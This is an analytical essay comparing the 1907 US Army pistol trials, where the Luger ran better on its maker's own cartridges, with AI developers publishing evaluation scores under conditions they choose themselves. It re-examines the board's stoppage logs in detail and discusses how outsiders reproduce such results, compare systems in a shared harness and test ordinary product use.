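# Vendor-supplied test conditions: the .45 Luger in the 1907 US Army trials and the independent reproduction of AI developers' evaluation results

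## How a test result depends on more than the thing tested

In 1907 a board of US Army officers tested Georg Luger's .45 calibre pistol with cartridges from the government's Frankford Arsenal and with cartridges supplied by Luger and his firm, the German arms maker DWM. The pistol ran much better on the maker's cartridges, though still not well enough for the board. AI developers now publish test scores that also depend on conditions they choose, and outsiders cannot always reproduce those conditions. In both cases the maker controls part of the test, which makes the result harder to interpret and check.

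The Army wanted a new sidearm because officers in the field during its war in the Philippines reported that the .38 calibre bullets from its standard revolver failed to stop Moro fighters (Shooting Sports USA, *The 1907 Army Pistol Trials*, 2016). Captain John T. Thompson and Major Louis LaGarde then fired a range of bullets into cattle, horses and human cadavers. In their March 1904 report, transcribed on the website Unblinking Eye, they concluded that a military pistol or revolver should fire a bullet of at least .45 calibre.

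That settled the size of the bullet but not which weapon should fire it. A board of five officers took up the question at Springfield Armory, Massachusetts, in January and March 1907. The War Department's *Report of Board on Tests of Revolvers and Automatic Pistols* (1907) lists ten weapons: seven self-loading pistols (the board called them automatic), two ordinary revolvers, and one that used its recoil to cock itself. The board had orders to find the design best suited to military service and to say whether it improved on the .38 revolver enough to justify adopting it.

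A test condition is anything other than the tested object that can change the result. The cartridge was one such condition in 1907. The person holding the pistol was another, since the board's programme allowed the inventor or his representative to operate the weapon in the opening tests and the rapid-fire trials. A condition is vendor-supplied when the maker chooses or provides it. The officers understood that a bad condition could spoil a result, and their programme required them to open any cartridge that misfired, look for the cause, and repeat the test if the ammunition was to blame.

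### What the cartridge does in a self-loading pistol

A self-loading pistol uses energy from each shot to pull out the empty case, throw it clear, cock the weapon and load the next round, according to *Autoloading*, a training page from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency.

The Luger uses recoil to reload itself. The burning powder drives the bullet forward and pushes the barrel and breech backward. The barrel and breech travel locked together for about half an inch, which keeps the chamber shut while the pressure inside it is highest. Then a jointed arm behind the breech, the toggle, strikes the frame and folds upward. The breechblock continues backward alone, pulls the empty case out of the chamber, ejects it and compresses a spring. The spring then drives the block forward, the block pushes the top cartridge from the magazine into the chamber,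 and the toggle straightens and locks.

One cartridge has to supply the energy for all of this. If it is too weak, the moving parts may stop short and fail to extract the case, pick up the next round or close fully. If it is too strong, the extractor can tear the rim of the case instead of pulling the case out. NRA Women's *Troubleshooting Semi-Automatic Pistol Malfunctions* (2025) lists both faults and adds that a flat-nosed bullet may catch where a round-nosed one slides in. The 1907 board noticed that the Luger relied mainly on leftover momentum, not the spring, for the last push of the cartridge into the chamber, so a weak round presumably left little force to spare for that step.

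Each cartridge in a revolver sits in its own chamber in a cylinder. Pulling the trigger turns the cylinder, then raises and drops the hammer, so the mechanism doesn't depend on how hard the previous cartridge fired. If a cartridge fails, the shooter pulls the trigger again to bring the next one round, whereas a misfire in a self-loading pistol takes two hands to clear. The War Department report lists the need for ammunition "manufactured with special care" as a disadvantage of automatics, and the ability to use ammunition "of wide divergence in characteristics, including blanks" as an advantage of revolvers. Still, some cartridges would not enter the cylinder of the Colt revolver on trial, and when the officers measured its chambers, they found them slightly too small.

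A self-loading pistol can keep working when the powder charge changes. The board's officers fired twelve rounds with reduced charges from each of the Colt, Luger and Savage pistols, four at 25 per cent below normal pressure, four at 15 per cent below and four at 10 per cent below, and logged normal action throughout. Twelve rounds are too few to rule out occasional jams, because a pistol that jams on one shot in twenty will get through twelve without a jam more than half the time. The board also fired five overcharged rounds from each pistol, but the programme had the shooter load them singly, so they did not test whether the pistol could feed itself. The mechanism explains why a cartridge can cause a stoppage (any malfunction, misfire or jam), but finding out how often it does so requires counting stoppages.

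### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation also produces a single score that reflects both the object tested and the test conditions. The object is a model, a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and generates text in reply. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as fixing 200 faults in real software, each with automatic checks that pass only when the fault is gone.

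A model alone cannot open a file or run a program. The tester therefore puts it inside a harness, software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, runs its commands, returns the results and controls retries. A budget limits what the system may use on each task, whether attempts, time, money or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A scoring rule defines success. If the checks pass on 120 of the 200 tasks, the score is 60 per cent. That score depends on the tasks, the harness, the budget and the scoring rule as well as the model, though readers tend to associate it with the model alone.

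OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes much the same point to outside testers. In its example, a model may finish a task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler one. The playbook calls the effort to draw out a capability "elicitation" and warns that poor elicitation produces a score below what the system can do. Safeguards, the filters and refusals a developer adds to a model, can also lower a score, because a model that declines a task gets no credit for being able to do it.

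Developers commonly publish a model's scores on the day they launch it, before most outsiders can run it. The tasks may come from an independent group, but the developer usually chooses the harness, the budget and how much effort goes into elicitation. A maker knows its own product best and has a fair claim to show what it can do, as Luger had with his cartridges. But when the scores are published, nobody else has yet tried the conditions that produced them.

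### Reproduction, common conditions and ordinary use

Computing has borrowed measurement science's terms for the ways of checking such a number. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a scholarly society that awards badges to papers whose results hold up. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability to mean that the same team can get its own result again with the same set-up. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same set-up, which in computing means the original authors' code and data. The result is replicated when a different team obtains it with a set-up it built independently.

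The ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020, so older papers may use the words the other way round. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found whole disciplines using them in opposite senses. The Academies define reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results from studies that each gathered their own data. AI evaluations don't fit that division neatly, because a second run with the same tasks and code still produces new answers from the model, and so new data. The ACM's division, by team and set-up, is easier to apply.

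On that pattern, reproducing an AI result means having an outside party run the developer's evaluation under the developer's conditions and compare the results. The ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance suited to the kind of experiment, close enough that the paper's main claims still hold. Some tolerance is necessary even under identical conditions, because a model's output is usually partly random. For the 60 per cent score on 200 tasks, if success on one task does not affect another, the standard deviation between runs is at most about three and a half percentage points. A second score of 57 per cent would therefore be unremarkable, but a score of 40 per cent would need an explanation.

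The ACM concedes that a re-run on the authors' own materials is a weak form of confirmation, though a worthwhile first step. If the scoring rule marks a bad answer as correct, the second team's re-run will repeat the error. Even an exact match therefore shows only that the developer accurately reported what happened under its conditions, not whether those conditions were sensible.

A common-condition test measures how competitors perform when all face the same conditions, which may not be the ones any of them prefers. The Army planned its trial this way. General William Crozier, the Chief of Ordnance, told the makers he invited that their guns should work with Frankford Arsenal cartridges and no others, according to Shooting Sports USA. But the board also fired Luger's cartridges in the Luger and commercial ones in the Colt and the Savage. The AI equivalent is what OpenAI calls a controlled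 comparison, in which the tester fixes the tasks, scoring and budget, and runs every model in a shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. METR, an independent evaluator, does this when it estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. When it added tasks and changed its testing software, it reran models under the new setup to keep the figures comparable.

Test conditions can favour one competitor even when they are the same for everyone. By the magazine's account, Colt had been working on the .45 cartridge since February 1904, and delays took up most of 1906 while makers altered their designs to suit the Army's requirements. A shared harness can have the same effect. OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as a possible fixed harness for comparing different companies' systems. That may be a good choice, but a tester would want to know whether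 rival models do worse in it than in their own developers' harnesses.

Neither kind of test shows how well something will work for ordinary users. The 1907 board said that firing special commercial ammunition and arsenal ammunition at an armory gave too little basis for judging how reliable the pistols would be in actual service. It wanted a service test, in which cavalry troops would carry the weapons for at least a year and record every stoppage and repair. Crozier doubted that this was a good way to compare pistols with revolvers. He argued that soldiers in a peacetime garrison look after their weapons, and that the board's own rough treatment made for a better comparison. His objection is a good one, because ordinary use can be gentler than the use that matters most.

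For an AI model, ordinary use means the product as customers receive it, with its safeguards on, its built-in harness, and whatever budget the customer's plan allows. OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, reasoning that users are likely to rely on the same interface. The request makes sense, but it adds a vendor-supplied condition to their tests.

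These tests can give different results that are all correct. A developer's score of 60 per cent might reproduce exactly, but drop to 45 in a shared harness and 40 in the paid product. This causes problems when a reader mistakes one figure for another, or when only the developer can recreate the conditions behind the highest one. The Luger was close to the second case in 1907. Its designer told the board that the pistol needed a particular powder, which nobody could then buy in the United States, so an American armory that wanted to repeat his best results would have had to ask him for the cartridges.

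A result that appears only under conditions the maker controls shows at least that the maker's combination of object and conditions performed as recorded. Its value to a buyer depends on how much better the result was than under other conditions, whether it was good enough, and whether the buyer could ever have the same conditions. Much of this can still be checked for the Luger, because the officers recorded the round number of nearly every failure and the kind of cartridge they were firing.

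## What the 1907 board measured with each kind of ammunition

The five officers signed their report on 28 March 1907, and the Army printed it as an appendix to the War Department's *Report of the Chief of Ordnance* (1907). According to the table in paragraph 19, which summarizes their round-by-round logs, the Luger had 29 stoppages in 225 rounds with Frankford Arsenal ammunition (about 13 per hundred) and 18 in 746 with Luger ammunition (about 2.4 per hundred). The logs also show a higher stoppage rate with Frankford Arsenal ammunition, but the board fired most of those rounds late in the trial, after it had sandblasted and rusted the pistol.

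### The programme

The inventor or his representative took the pistol apart, reassembled it and fired 20 rounds. The officers then measured bullet speed, accuracy and penetration, and the maker's representative fired three magazines quickly at a target and three more into a sand butt without aiming. In the endurance test that followed, 500 rounds were fired at a deliberate pace, with a pause for cooling after every 50. The officers measured bullet speed again, then tested the pistol with reduced charges, excess charges and a cartridge with a primer thinned so that the firing pin would pierce it.

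The dust and rust tests came last. For dust, the testers corked both ends of the barrel, shut the pistol in a box and blew fine sand at it for a minute, once with the magazine empty and once with it loaded. Before firing, the operator could blow or shake the sand off, or wipe it off with his bare hand. For rust, the programme called for boiling the mechanism in soda to strip the grease, soaking the pistol for five minutes in a saturated solution of sal ammoniac (a corrosive salt), and hanging it indoors for 22 hours before firing. The board could then add any other tests it wanted.

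The programme fixed how many rounds to fire but set no numerical pass mark, such as a maximum number of stoppages. The board's specifications required only "reasonable certainty of action" in loading and ejection, and paragraph 25 of the report says that a pistol's reliability should equal or closely approach a revolver's. If a weapon failed a test, the officers could choose whether to continue. They stopped testing the White-Merrill pistol after 211 rounds, and the Bergmann when its hammer proved too weak to set off the cartridges. The Luger fired 1,022 rounds, more than any other self-loading pistol in the trial.

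The rule that a test be repeated if a cartridge caused a misfire gave the makers limited protection because it covered only misfires. Just four of the 29 stoppages listed in the table for the Luger with government ammunition were misfires, and all four cartridges fired on the second attempt. The rule did not cover a cartridge that jammed on its way into the chamber, even if the cartridge's shape or charge was to blame.

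The pistols also used different ammunition. The Colt and the Savage fired Frankford Arsenal cartridges throughout the regular programme. The Luger's log opens with a note that the rounds were Luger's own "except where specifically stated otherwise", and the exceptions before the dust test total 57 rounds. The Luger therefore went through its endurance, dust and rust tests with vendor-supplied cartridges. Crozier had called for the opposite in his invitation, and the log gives no reason for the change.

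### The Luger's record, round by round

The board's table separates three kinds of stoppage. A misfire is a cartridge that fails to go off, and a jam is a cartridge or empty case that sticks. A malfunction is any other failure of the mechanism, such as a breech that doesn't fully close. The table leaves out the dust and rust tests.

The log's totals nearly match the table's. For government ammunition, the log has the same 17 jams and four misfires but seven malfunctions instead of eight, for a total of 28 instead of 29. For Luger ammunition, both show 18 stoppages, but the log's entries add up to 748 rounds and the table has 746. These differences are clerical, and neither changes the overall result.

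Dividing the log by stage does change it.

| Stage of the trial | Government rounds | Stoppages | Luger rounds | Stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dust and rust tests | 57 | 1 | 584 | 13 |
| After them, magazine spring intact | 112 | 17 | 157 | 4 |
| After them, magazine spring shortened | 56 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 225 | 28 | 748 | 18 |

The board fired more than three-quarters of the Luger rounds before the sand test and the sal ammoniac rust test, and three-quarters of the government rounds after them. It logged one oiling after the rust test and no cleaning until round 1,003, so the pistol had been through much harsher treatment by the time it fired most of the government rounds.

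The shortened spring is a second complication. Towards the end, over the course of 56 government rounds, someone cut three coils, one at a time, from the spring that pushes cartridges up through the magazine. The log contains no reason for this, but it was probably an attempt to stop the jams, most of which had left a cartridge pointing upward in front of the bolt. It didn't work. The pistol stopped ten times in those 56 rounds, or about 18 times per hundred, compared with 15 per hundred on government rounds with the spring intact. The board still counted those ten stoppages against the Luger in its table, along with one more in the seven Luger cartridges fired with the shortened spring.

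Rough treatment alone doesn't explain why stoppages with government rounds rose from one in 57 before the dust and rust tests to 17 in 112 after them. The same battered pistol fired the Luger rounds, and their stoppage rate rose only from 2.2 per hundred before the tests to 2.5 after them with the spring intact.

The early government sample is small, and 17 of its rounds were the reduced and excess charges. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the change, because at the later rate of 15 per hundred, a run as good as the early one would occur less than once in a hundred tries. The sand, the corrosion, the wear of nearly 700 rounds or a change in the cartridges themselves had made government ammunition perform much worse in this pistol, while Luger's performed about as it had before. The table's 13 per hundred is an average over both periods, so it would have been lower if the board had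 fired more of its government rounds early.

### Three runs of 56 rounds

The fairest comparison in the log is a sequence of three consecutive supplementary tests, labelled p, q and r. The board fired 56 government rounds from the arsenal (eight full magazines), then 56 of Luger's, then another 56 government rounds. It used the same pistol for all three tests, and the magazine spring was still intact.

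In test p the pistol stopped eight times. Four cartridges lodged between the bolt and the receiver with the bullet pointing straight up, two failed to seat fully in the chamber, and two misfired. In test q, with Luger's cartridges, it stopped twice, once because it failed to load and once because a cartridge tipped up and caught. In test r it stopped nine times. Six stoppages were the same upward jam as in test p, one cartridge did not seat, one misfired, and the pistol threw one live round onto the floor without chambering it.

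The trouble went away when the board switched ammunition and came back when it switched back, a pattern that gradual wear doesn't produce. If the board had fired only one government run and then one Luger run, a critic could have said that the pistol had loosened up in between. With the order reversed, the critic could have said that it was wearing out.

Chance could explain the difference between the cartridges, but this is unlikely. If the cartridge made no difference and the 19 stoppages in tests p, q and r fell at random among the 168 rounds, the 56 Luger rounds in test q would have two or fewer stoppages slightly less than one time in fifty. Test o, fired immediately before, adds 98 Luger rounds with two stoppages. Across all four tests, there were four stoppages in 154 Luger rounds and 17 in 112 government rounds, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.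 Misfires account for only a small part of the difference, since tests p, q and r still had six, two and eight stoppages without them.

Those odds assume that each round is independent of the last, which is doubtful. In test r the pistol stopped on rounds 933, 935 and 938, and in test p on 830, 833 and 838. A bent magazine lip or a bad box of cartridges could cause such clusters. Clustering makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance than it would be with independent rounds, though the clustering would have to be strong to account for the whole gap.

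The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. Two stoppages in 56 rounds is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from under half a per cent to about 12 per cent, and 17 in 112 with anything from about 9 to 23 per cent. The log therefore supports the conclusion that this pistol, in the condition it had reached, ran better on Luger's cartridges than on the arsenal's. It isn't enough to establish that Luger's cartridges cut stoppages to a quarter, and it is even weaker evidence about .45 Lugers in general, because the board tested only one.

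### Luger's cartridges were the slower ones

The board fired ten rounds of each kind from the Luger and measured their velocity 25 feet from the muzzle. The government rounds averaged 808.9 feet per second and Luger's averaged 762.6. The specifications required an initial velocity of at least 800. A heavy pistol bullet loses only a few feet per second over the first 25 feet, so the government cartridge met the requirement in this pistol and Luger's fell clearly short. After the endurance test, five more of Luger's rounds averaged 750.4.

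The log does not record whether both bullets weighed the same. If they did, Luger's carried about 11 per cent less energy. The trial grew out of complaints about feeble bullets, and the pistol may have run more smoothly on the maker's ammunition partly because those rounds had less of the power the Army wanted. A table of stoppages cannot show that difference in power.

The board does not seem to have treated 800 feet per second as a strict minimum. It recommended the Colt, which averaged 793.8 feet per second on government ammunition at the start of its trial and 775 after the endurance test. The Savage's figures were 815 and 803.8. The board did not list velocity among its reasons for rejecting the Luger.

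The board's measurements show that Luger's cartridges fired bullets about 46 feet per second slower than the arsenal's. Shooting Sports USA later described them as special "hot rounds" with a faster-burning powder, but "hot" normally suggests a more powerful cartridge. Luger's load could still have produced higher chamber pressure, because a fast powder can raise pressure without making the bullet faster, and the board published no pressure figure for it.

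Luger's cartridges did not give steadier speeds either. Vlim (2007), a moderator on the collectors' site LugerForum, writes that Luger and DWM made their own ammunition because Frankford Arsenal's was unevenly loaded. But in the ten-round samples from the Luger, government bullets ranged from 802 to 835 feet per second, while Luger's varied more, from 729 to 790. Arsenal rounds varied more in the other pistols than in the Luger, by as much as 100 feet per second in one set of five from the Colt. Small samples of speed are weak evidence about pressure.

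### How the ranking changes with the cartridge

In the endurance test alone, the Luger was more reliable than the Colt and the Savage. It stopped nine times in 506 rounds, about a third of the rate of the Colt, which stopped 25 times in 500. The Savage stopped 33 times in 500. This test was the longest in the programme and the one designed to measure reliability.

But the Luger fired its maker's cartridges, while the Colt and the Savage fired the government's. The board later tested the Colt and the Savage with commercial ammunition too, so the three pistols can be compared on similar terms. The results for the revolvers, which all fired government ammunition, show the standard the officers had in mind.

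| Weapon | Ammunition | Rounds | Stoppages | Per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colt pistol | Government | 604 | 25 | 4.1 |
| Savage pistol | Government | 631 | 43 | 6.8 |
| Luger pistol | Government | 225 | 29 | 12.9 |
| Colt pistol | Commercial | 300 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Luger pistol | Luger | 746 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Savage pistol | Commercial | 250 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Colt revolver | Government | 1,056 | 18 | 1.7 |
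| Smith & Wesson revolver | Government | 1,136 | 6 | 0.5 |

The Luger ranks last when all three pistols use government ammunition, and second, behind the Colt, when each uses commercial or maker's cartridges. It can rank first without any miscounting if its result on the cartridge that suited it best is compared with its rivals' results on a cartridge that suited them less. All three pistols did better with commercial or maker's cartridges than with government ammunition, the Colt and the Savage by a factor of about two.

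Even the like-for-like figures are not fully comparable, because the Colt and the Savage fired all their government rounds in the table before the dust and rust tests, while the Luger fired most of its afterwards. If only the rounds fired before those tests are counted, the Luger returns to first place with government ammunition, with one stoppage in 57 rounds. That ranking means little, because the Colt fired its first 190 government rounds without a stoppage and began to jam only in the middle of the endurance test. To compare the pistols at the same age and state of wear, the board would have had to fire several hundred government rounds through a clean Luger, which it did not do.

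The results with commercial ammunition also have problems. The Colt's came from a second, previously unused pistol with a modified hammer, so the improvement from 4.1 to 1.7 stoppages per hundred rounds reflects a different gun as well as different cartridges. The Savage fired its commercial rounds after the dust and rust tests, but with a new barrel chambered for that ammunition. Six of its eight stoppages were failures to eject the last empty case of a series, which the shooter could fix with one hand by tipping the pistol over. The log lists slightly more problems, with eight such failures and two jams, though one round appears under both. Without the six failures in the board's table, the Savage had two stoppages in 250 rounds, a better result than the Luger's or the Colt's.

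When each pistol fired its favoured ammunition, commercial or maker's cartridges, the Colt's lead over the Luger was also too small to be good evidence that it was more reliable. A pistol with the Luger's stoppage rate would have had five or fewer stoppages in 300 rounds about one time in four. The numerical evidence is stronger for government cartridges, but that comparison was less well controlled because the two pistols were in such different condition.

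Some of the Luger's advantage in accuracy may also have come from its cartridge. At 75 feet its shots strayed 1.3 inches on average from the centre of the group, compared with 1.9 for the Savage and 2.4 for the Colt, but the Luger again had its own, slower ammunition. When the board tried two loads in each of the revolvers, the slower load grouped more tightly in both: 1.3 inches against 1.6 in the Colt revolver and 0.9 against 1.5 in the Smith & Wesson.

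The revolvers did better than most of these figures, and all their stoppages in the table were misfires, which delayed the shooter only briefly. All 18 of the Colt revolver's misfires happened before the board fitted a stronger mainspring. The revolver then fired another 450 rounds in an endurance series without a misfire. Clearing a jam in the Luger could require taking out the magazine and pulling back the bolt. When Luger himself emptied three magazines as fast as he could, using his own cartridges, two jams contributed to his time of 32 seconds for 21 shots. The Colt company's man fired the same number in under nine seconds.

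### Sand and rust

The Luger used its maker's cartridges throughout the dust and rust tests, so those results are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with the idea that it needed only the right ammunition. In the dust test, Georg Luger took 2 minutes and 50 seconds to fire a magazine he had loaded after the sand blast, and 2 minutes and 32 seconds to fire one that had been in the pistol during it. Each time, he then asked to fire another magazine. Over the four magazines, 28 rounds in all, the pistol stopped nine times, mostly because a cartridge had not gone fully into the chamber.

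The Savage needed less than a minute for its magazine in each version. The Colt took 1 minute and 56 seconds in the first. Its time in the second is 1 minute and 53 seconds in the board's summary but 53 seconds in the log, and the report doesn't settle which is right. The Colt was quicker than the Luger either way, and its log records no stoppage in 28 sandy rounds. The Savage misfired three times in 16 rounds and jammed on one of the same rounds.

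The rust test separated the pistols further. The Colt and the Savage still loaded themselves after a night of corrosion, though the Colt's slide twice needed a push to close. Luger had to pull back his pistol's bolt and force it closed by hand for each of 14 shots. After he oiled the pistol without taking it apart, the next seven rounds fired normally.

The board admitted that service conditions would not often be this severe. Each pistol was tested only once and cleaned by its own maker's representative, so one bad night is weak evidence about a design. But the rivals got through these tests with government cartridges, so the difference in ammunition, if it favoured anyone, should have favoured the Luger.

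### The verdict

The officers could have recommended any of the three pistols for a service test, the closest thing to a pass in the trial. They chose the Colt and the Savage. The Luger had "manifest advantages in many particulars", according to paragraph 24 of the War Department report, which then gives three reasons for not recommending it.

The first reason was reliability: "its certainty of action, even with Luger ammunition, is not considered satisfactory". This refers to the maker's own cartridges, so the claim that the Luger passed with them is wrong.

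The second was that the pistol relied on momentum to seat the cartridge, while the officers wanted a positive push from a spring. There is some evidence for their view in the log. In the endurance test, which used Luger's ammunition, six of the nine stoppages were jams that the shooter cleared by striking the toggle. Striking it pushes the breech shut, so the mechanism had probably run out of force just before closing. Most of the stoppages in the sand test were of the same kind.

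The third reason was the lack of an American supply of Luger's powder. This objection would have applied even if his cartridges had caused no stoppages.

The board judged all three pistols partly on ammunition that suited them. It favored the Colt and the Savage because each had shown "promising certainty of action" with commercial cartridges adapted to it. The stoppage counts alone don't justify sending those two forward and holding the Luger back. The Luger's 18 stoppages in 746 rounds are hard to distinguish from the Colt's five in 300, and its rate is lower than the Savage's eight in 250 unless the easily cleared failures to eject are set aside. The dust and rust tests separate the Luger from the others much more clearly. Paragraph 24 doesn't mention those tests, but the paragraphs just before it do, and the results probably influenced the officers' view of the Luger's reliability.

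Later summaries tend to omit one part of this result or the other. Shooting Sports USA reports the negative finding but ends its account of the Luger with the Army conceding that the pistol worked best with German-made rounds. It omits that the board found the pistol unsatisfactory with those rounds too. The *Refresher* on the trials, from the firearms history site Forgotten Weapons, attributes the Luger's reliability problems to "commercial ammunition". But the board's table lists commercial rounds only for the Colt and the Savage, and the Luger's worst figures by far were with cartridges from the government's arsenal.

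## Whether the pistol or the cartridges were at fault, and what the Army did next

The Luger ran better on its maker's cartridges in the 1907 log, but the reason cannot be determined from a count of stoppages. Luger's defenders blame the arsenal. Vlim writes that its rounds produced widely varying pressures, which made the pistol's locking mechanism hard to adjust. G. Sturgess, a historian of the Luger whose notes appear in Land of Borchardt's *One-of-a-kind configured .45 Cal Luger, stamped R1* (2014), adds that DWM copied the government cartridge to its own standard because the originals were poor and uneven. Bailey Brower, a historian of Savage pistols, reports that Savage and DWM both said after the trial that inconsistent loads had made their weapons look worse than they were.

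The board blamed the pistol more than the cartridges, citing the pistol's reliance on momentum to seat them and its failures even with Luger ammunition.

The pistol and the cartridges could both have been at fault. A mechanism with little force to spare may run well on cartridges of consistent power but stop on a weak one. It is harder to say how much of the trouble each caused.

### The arsenal's cartridge and DWM's copy

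The government cartridge was new in 1907 and descended from one made for Colt. According to Buffaloe's *The First .45 Auto*, the Union Metallic Cartridge Company was making rimless .45 rounds for Colt to test by April 1905. They had 200-grain bullets (about 13 grams) and a little over five grains of Bullseye powder. Frankford Arsenal had started its own experiments with the Winchester and Colt cartridge in 1904. Land of Borchardt's *FA406 article* says the arsenal had offered the Ordnance Office two designs by January 1906. The office chose the rimless one and ordered 10,000 rounds with a heavier 230-grain bullet. The rounds were stamped "FA 4 06" on the base.

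The heavier bullet was also longer, so the arsenal lengthened the case to hold it and its powder. DWM's copy, numbered 513, had the same dimensions. Better powders later allowed the 230-grain bullet to fit in the shorter commercial case, and Sturgess writes that the Army used this combination in its trials after 1908 and adopted it in 1911. The commercial case length below comes from Sight M1911's *45 Auto Cartridge History*, and the arsenal and 1911 lengths come from Land of Borchardt's measurements.

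| Cartridge | Case length | Bullet |
|---|---|---|
| Colt commercial, 1905 | 22.9 mm | 200 grains |
| Frankford Arsenal, 1906 | 23.5 mm | 230 grains |
| DWM 513 | Same as the arsenal's | Weight not recorded in the 1907 log |
| Army service cartridge, 1911 | 22.8 mm | 230 grains |

The difference is less than a millimetre, but a gunmaker cuts the chamber to fit the case. Sturgess found that a Luger with the later, shorter chamber will not close on a 1906 cartridge. In the longer chamber, the shorter cartridge slides in too far for the extractor to hold it properly. This is probably why Savage had to install a new barrel in 1907 before its pistol could fire commercial ammunition.

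### What the evidence supports

Frankford Arsenal seems to have had trouble making the cartridge. The Army had planned to start the trial on 12 September 1906, and Buffaloe lists manufacturing difficulties there among the reasons for the delay to January. Shooting Sports USA describes a second delay, when the cartridges showed so many defects in the first firings that the trial had to wait for a new batch of nearly 4,000 rounds.

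The board's dates fit that account. The officers met from 15 to 26 January, adjourned with authorization sent by telegraph, and reconvened on 20 March. However, their report includes no reason for the break, so the official record does not confirm the magazine's explanation.

Even if the January cartridges were bad, they may not have caused the Luger's jams. The log does not date the individual tests, but Georg Luger operated the pistol himself in the dust and rust tests. On 26 January, the day the board adjourned, he wrote to Crozier from New York to report his results at Springfield and mentioned an urgent need to return to Germany. If he went home and stayed there, those tests took place in January, and the government rounds that jammed so often afterwards may have come from the replacement batch. The pistol would then have done worse on the corrected cartridges than on the defective ones.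 This is only a possibility, since he could have returned in March, but it makes the January defects a doubtful explanation for the later jams.

The Colt's improvement on commercial ammunition is better evidence that the arsenal's cartridges were at fault. The Savage improved too, and when three different pistols all do worse with one cartridge, the cartridge is a likely cause.

But the improvement does not show that the arsenal's workmanship was bad, because the commercial cartridge was a different design. It had a shorter case and probably the 200-grain bullet, which would have been below the board's 230-grain minimum. Buffaloe suspects that Colt had done most of its testing with commercial rounds, so the pistol may have worked best with the cartridge its designers had used. The Luger provides a somewhat better comparison because DWM had copied the arsenal's dimensions, although Luger's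 powder was different and his bullets were slower.

Per round fired, the Smith & Wesson revolver failed much less often than the Colt with commercial ammunition, and the Luger jammed more often than the Colt with arsenal ammunition. Buffaloe quotes the Colt historian Donald Bady, who wrote that the Colt had fewer failures than any other weapon in the trial with commercial ammunition and the most jams of any finalist with arsenal ammunition. Both statements are true only of the raw counts.

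Pressure measurements would have tested Vlim's claim directly, but the board published none. Its programme called for special charges at fixed percentages above and below the normal pressure, so someone must have had a figure for it. The report gives neither that figure nor any measure of how much pressure varied from round to round. The velocity samples are only a rough substitute, and they do not favour Luger's cartridges.

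The reduced charges are also weak evidence against the pressure explanation. If ordinary variation in pressure was enough to stop the pistol, at least one of those twelve rounds should perhaps have caused a problem, although the pistol had not yet been through the sand and rust tests.

The magazine may also have been at fault. Sturgess fired a modern replica fitted with an original DWM barrel, and at first every round jammed with its nose in the receiver because the magazine fitted too loosely. After he glued in a strip to steady it, the replica would feed three or four rounds, but with a fuller magazine the spring pushed too hard and the jams returned. The 1907 pistol also tended to jam with the bullet pointing upward, and someone at Springfield shortened its magazine spring. The replica had a different frame and fired modern cartridges, so it is weak evidence of how well the original magazine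 fitted, but it does show that a similar jam can happen with sound ammunition.

The arsenal's cartridges probably made the Luger look worse than it was, but better cartridges would not have changed the result. Even with Luger's ammunition, the pistol stopped too often for the board and failed to load itself after the rust test. Its sensitivity to ammunition was also a military weakness, because the Army could not count on carefully made cartridges in wartime.

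### The powder Luger wanted

The powder Luger said he needed cannot be identified. The board did not name it, and neither do Vlim, Sturgess or Brower. It was presumably not Bullseye, because an American company was already loading that. A collectors' discussion, *The Army Tests the Triple Lock in 1907*, mentions a powder called RSQ, but for a revolver cartridge.

The Ordnance Department had had a similar supply problem before. In July 1902 it used up the proper ammunition while adjusting the sights on President Theodore Roosevelt's Luger, an earlier model in a smaller calibre. Phipps (1902) reported in *Letter from Frank H. Phipps to William Crozier* that he had asked Union Metallic whether it made a suitable cartridge. If it did not, there might be no seller in the country.

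Colt and Savage did not have this problem because their special ammunition was a commercial product sold in the United States. The board's log describes the Colt's as "the commercial ammunition sold for this weapon". The officers never explained why they credited the two American pistols with results from special cartridges but held Luger's powder against him. The most likely reason is that the Army could buy more of the commercial cartridges from American factories, but would have had to import Luger's powder or find a substitute and test the pistol again.

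That distinction was reasonable for a buyer to make, although it favoured the home manufacturers. It had nothing to do with how well the Luger worked, so a German army with the same log could have ignored the objection.

### What the board wanted from a service test

The board did not think testing with commercial cartridges had settled the matter for Colt and Savage either, because troops would expose both weapons and cartridges to handling and climates that no armory could reproduce.

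The board asked for enough Colts to equip three troops of cavalry, and enough Savages for another three, for a year-long service test. The men were to give up their existing weapons and use the pistols for everything. At each post, one more troop would carry Colt .45 revolvers and keep the same records. The revolver troops were important because the board required a pistol to be nearly as reliable as a revolver.

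In his comments of 23 April 1907, Crozier approved the pistols but opposed the revolvers. He saw the exercise as a way to develop the pistols, since a year with troops would expose faults and suggest fixes. He doubted that garrison use made a good comparison with revolvers, and he expected busy troop commanders to observe less carefully than the board had. The General Staff agreed, and the revolver troops were dropped from the plan.

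Garrison life was gentle, which is a reason to doubt the absolute number of stoppages, but the revolvers were there to provide a comparison. If a troop's pistols stopped twice in every hundred rounds, nobody could tell without revolvers at the same post whether the cause was the pistols, a bad batch of cartridges or careless cleaning. His plan was adequate for finding broken parts but poor for deciding whether to replace the revolver.

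The board had also wanted to send .45 revolvers at once to the troops in the Philippines. Crozier put the cost at about $40,000 and advised against it unless the Army expected serious fighting there within the year. The Army decided not to buy them for the time being.

### How the Luger came back, and why DWM declined

In May 1907 the Army invited Colt and Savage to supply 200 modified pistols each. Colt quoted delivery in ten months. Savage turned the order down, and on 18 May Crozier proposed buying 200 Lugers instead. The Adjutant General's office told him to go ahead.

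The board had declined to recommend the Luger less than two months earlier, and nothing in the correspondence suggests that anyone had fixed its faults. The pistol got another chance because a competitor had dropped out. The board did not recommend further tests of the Luger, although Buffaloe writes that it did.

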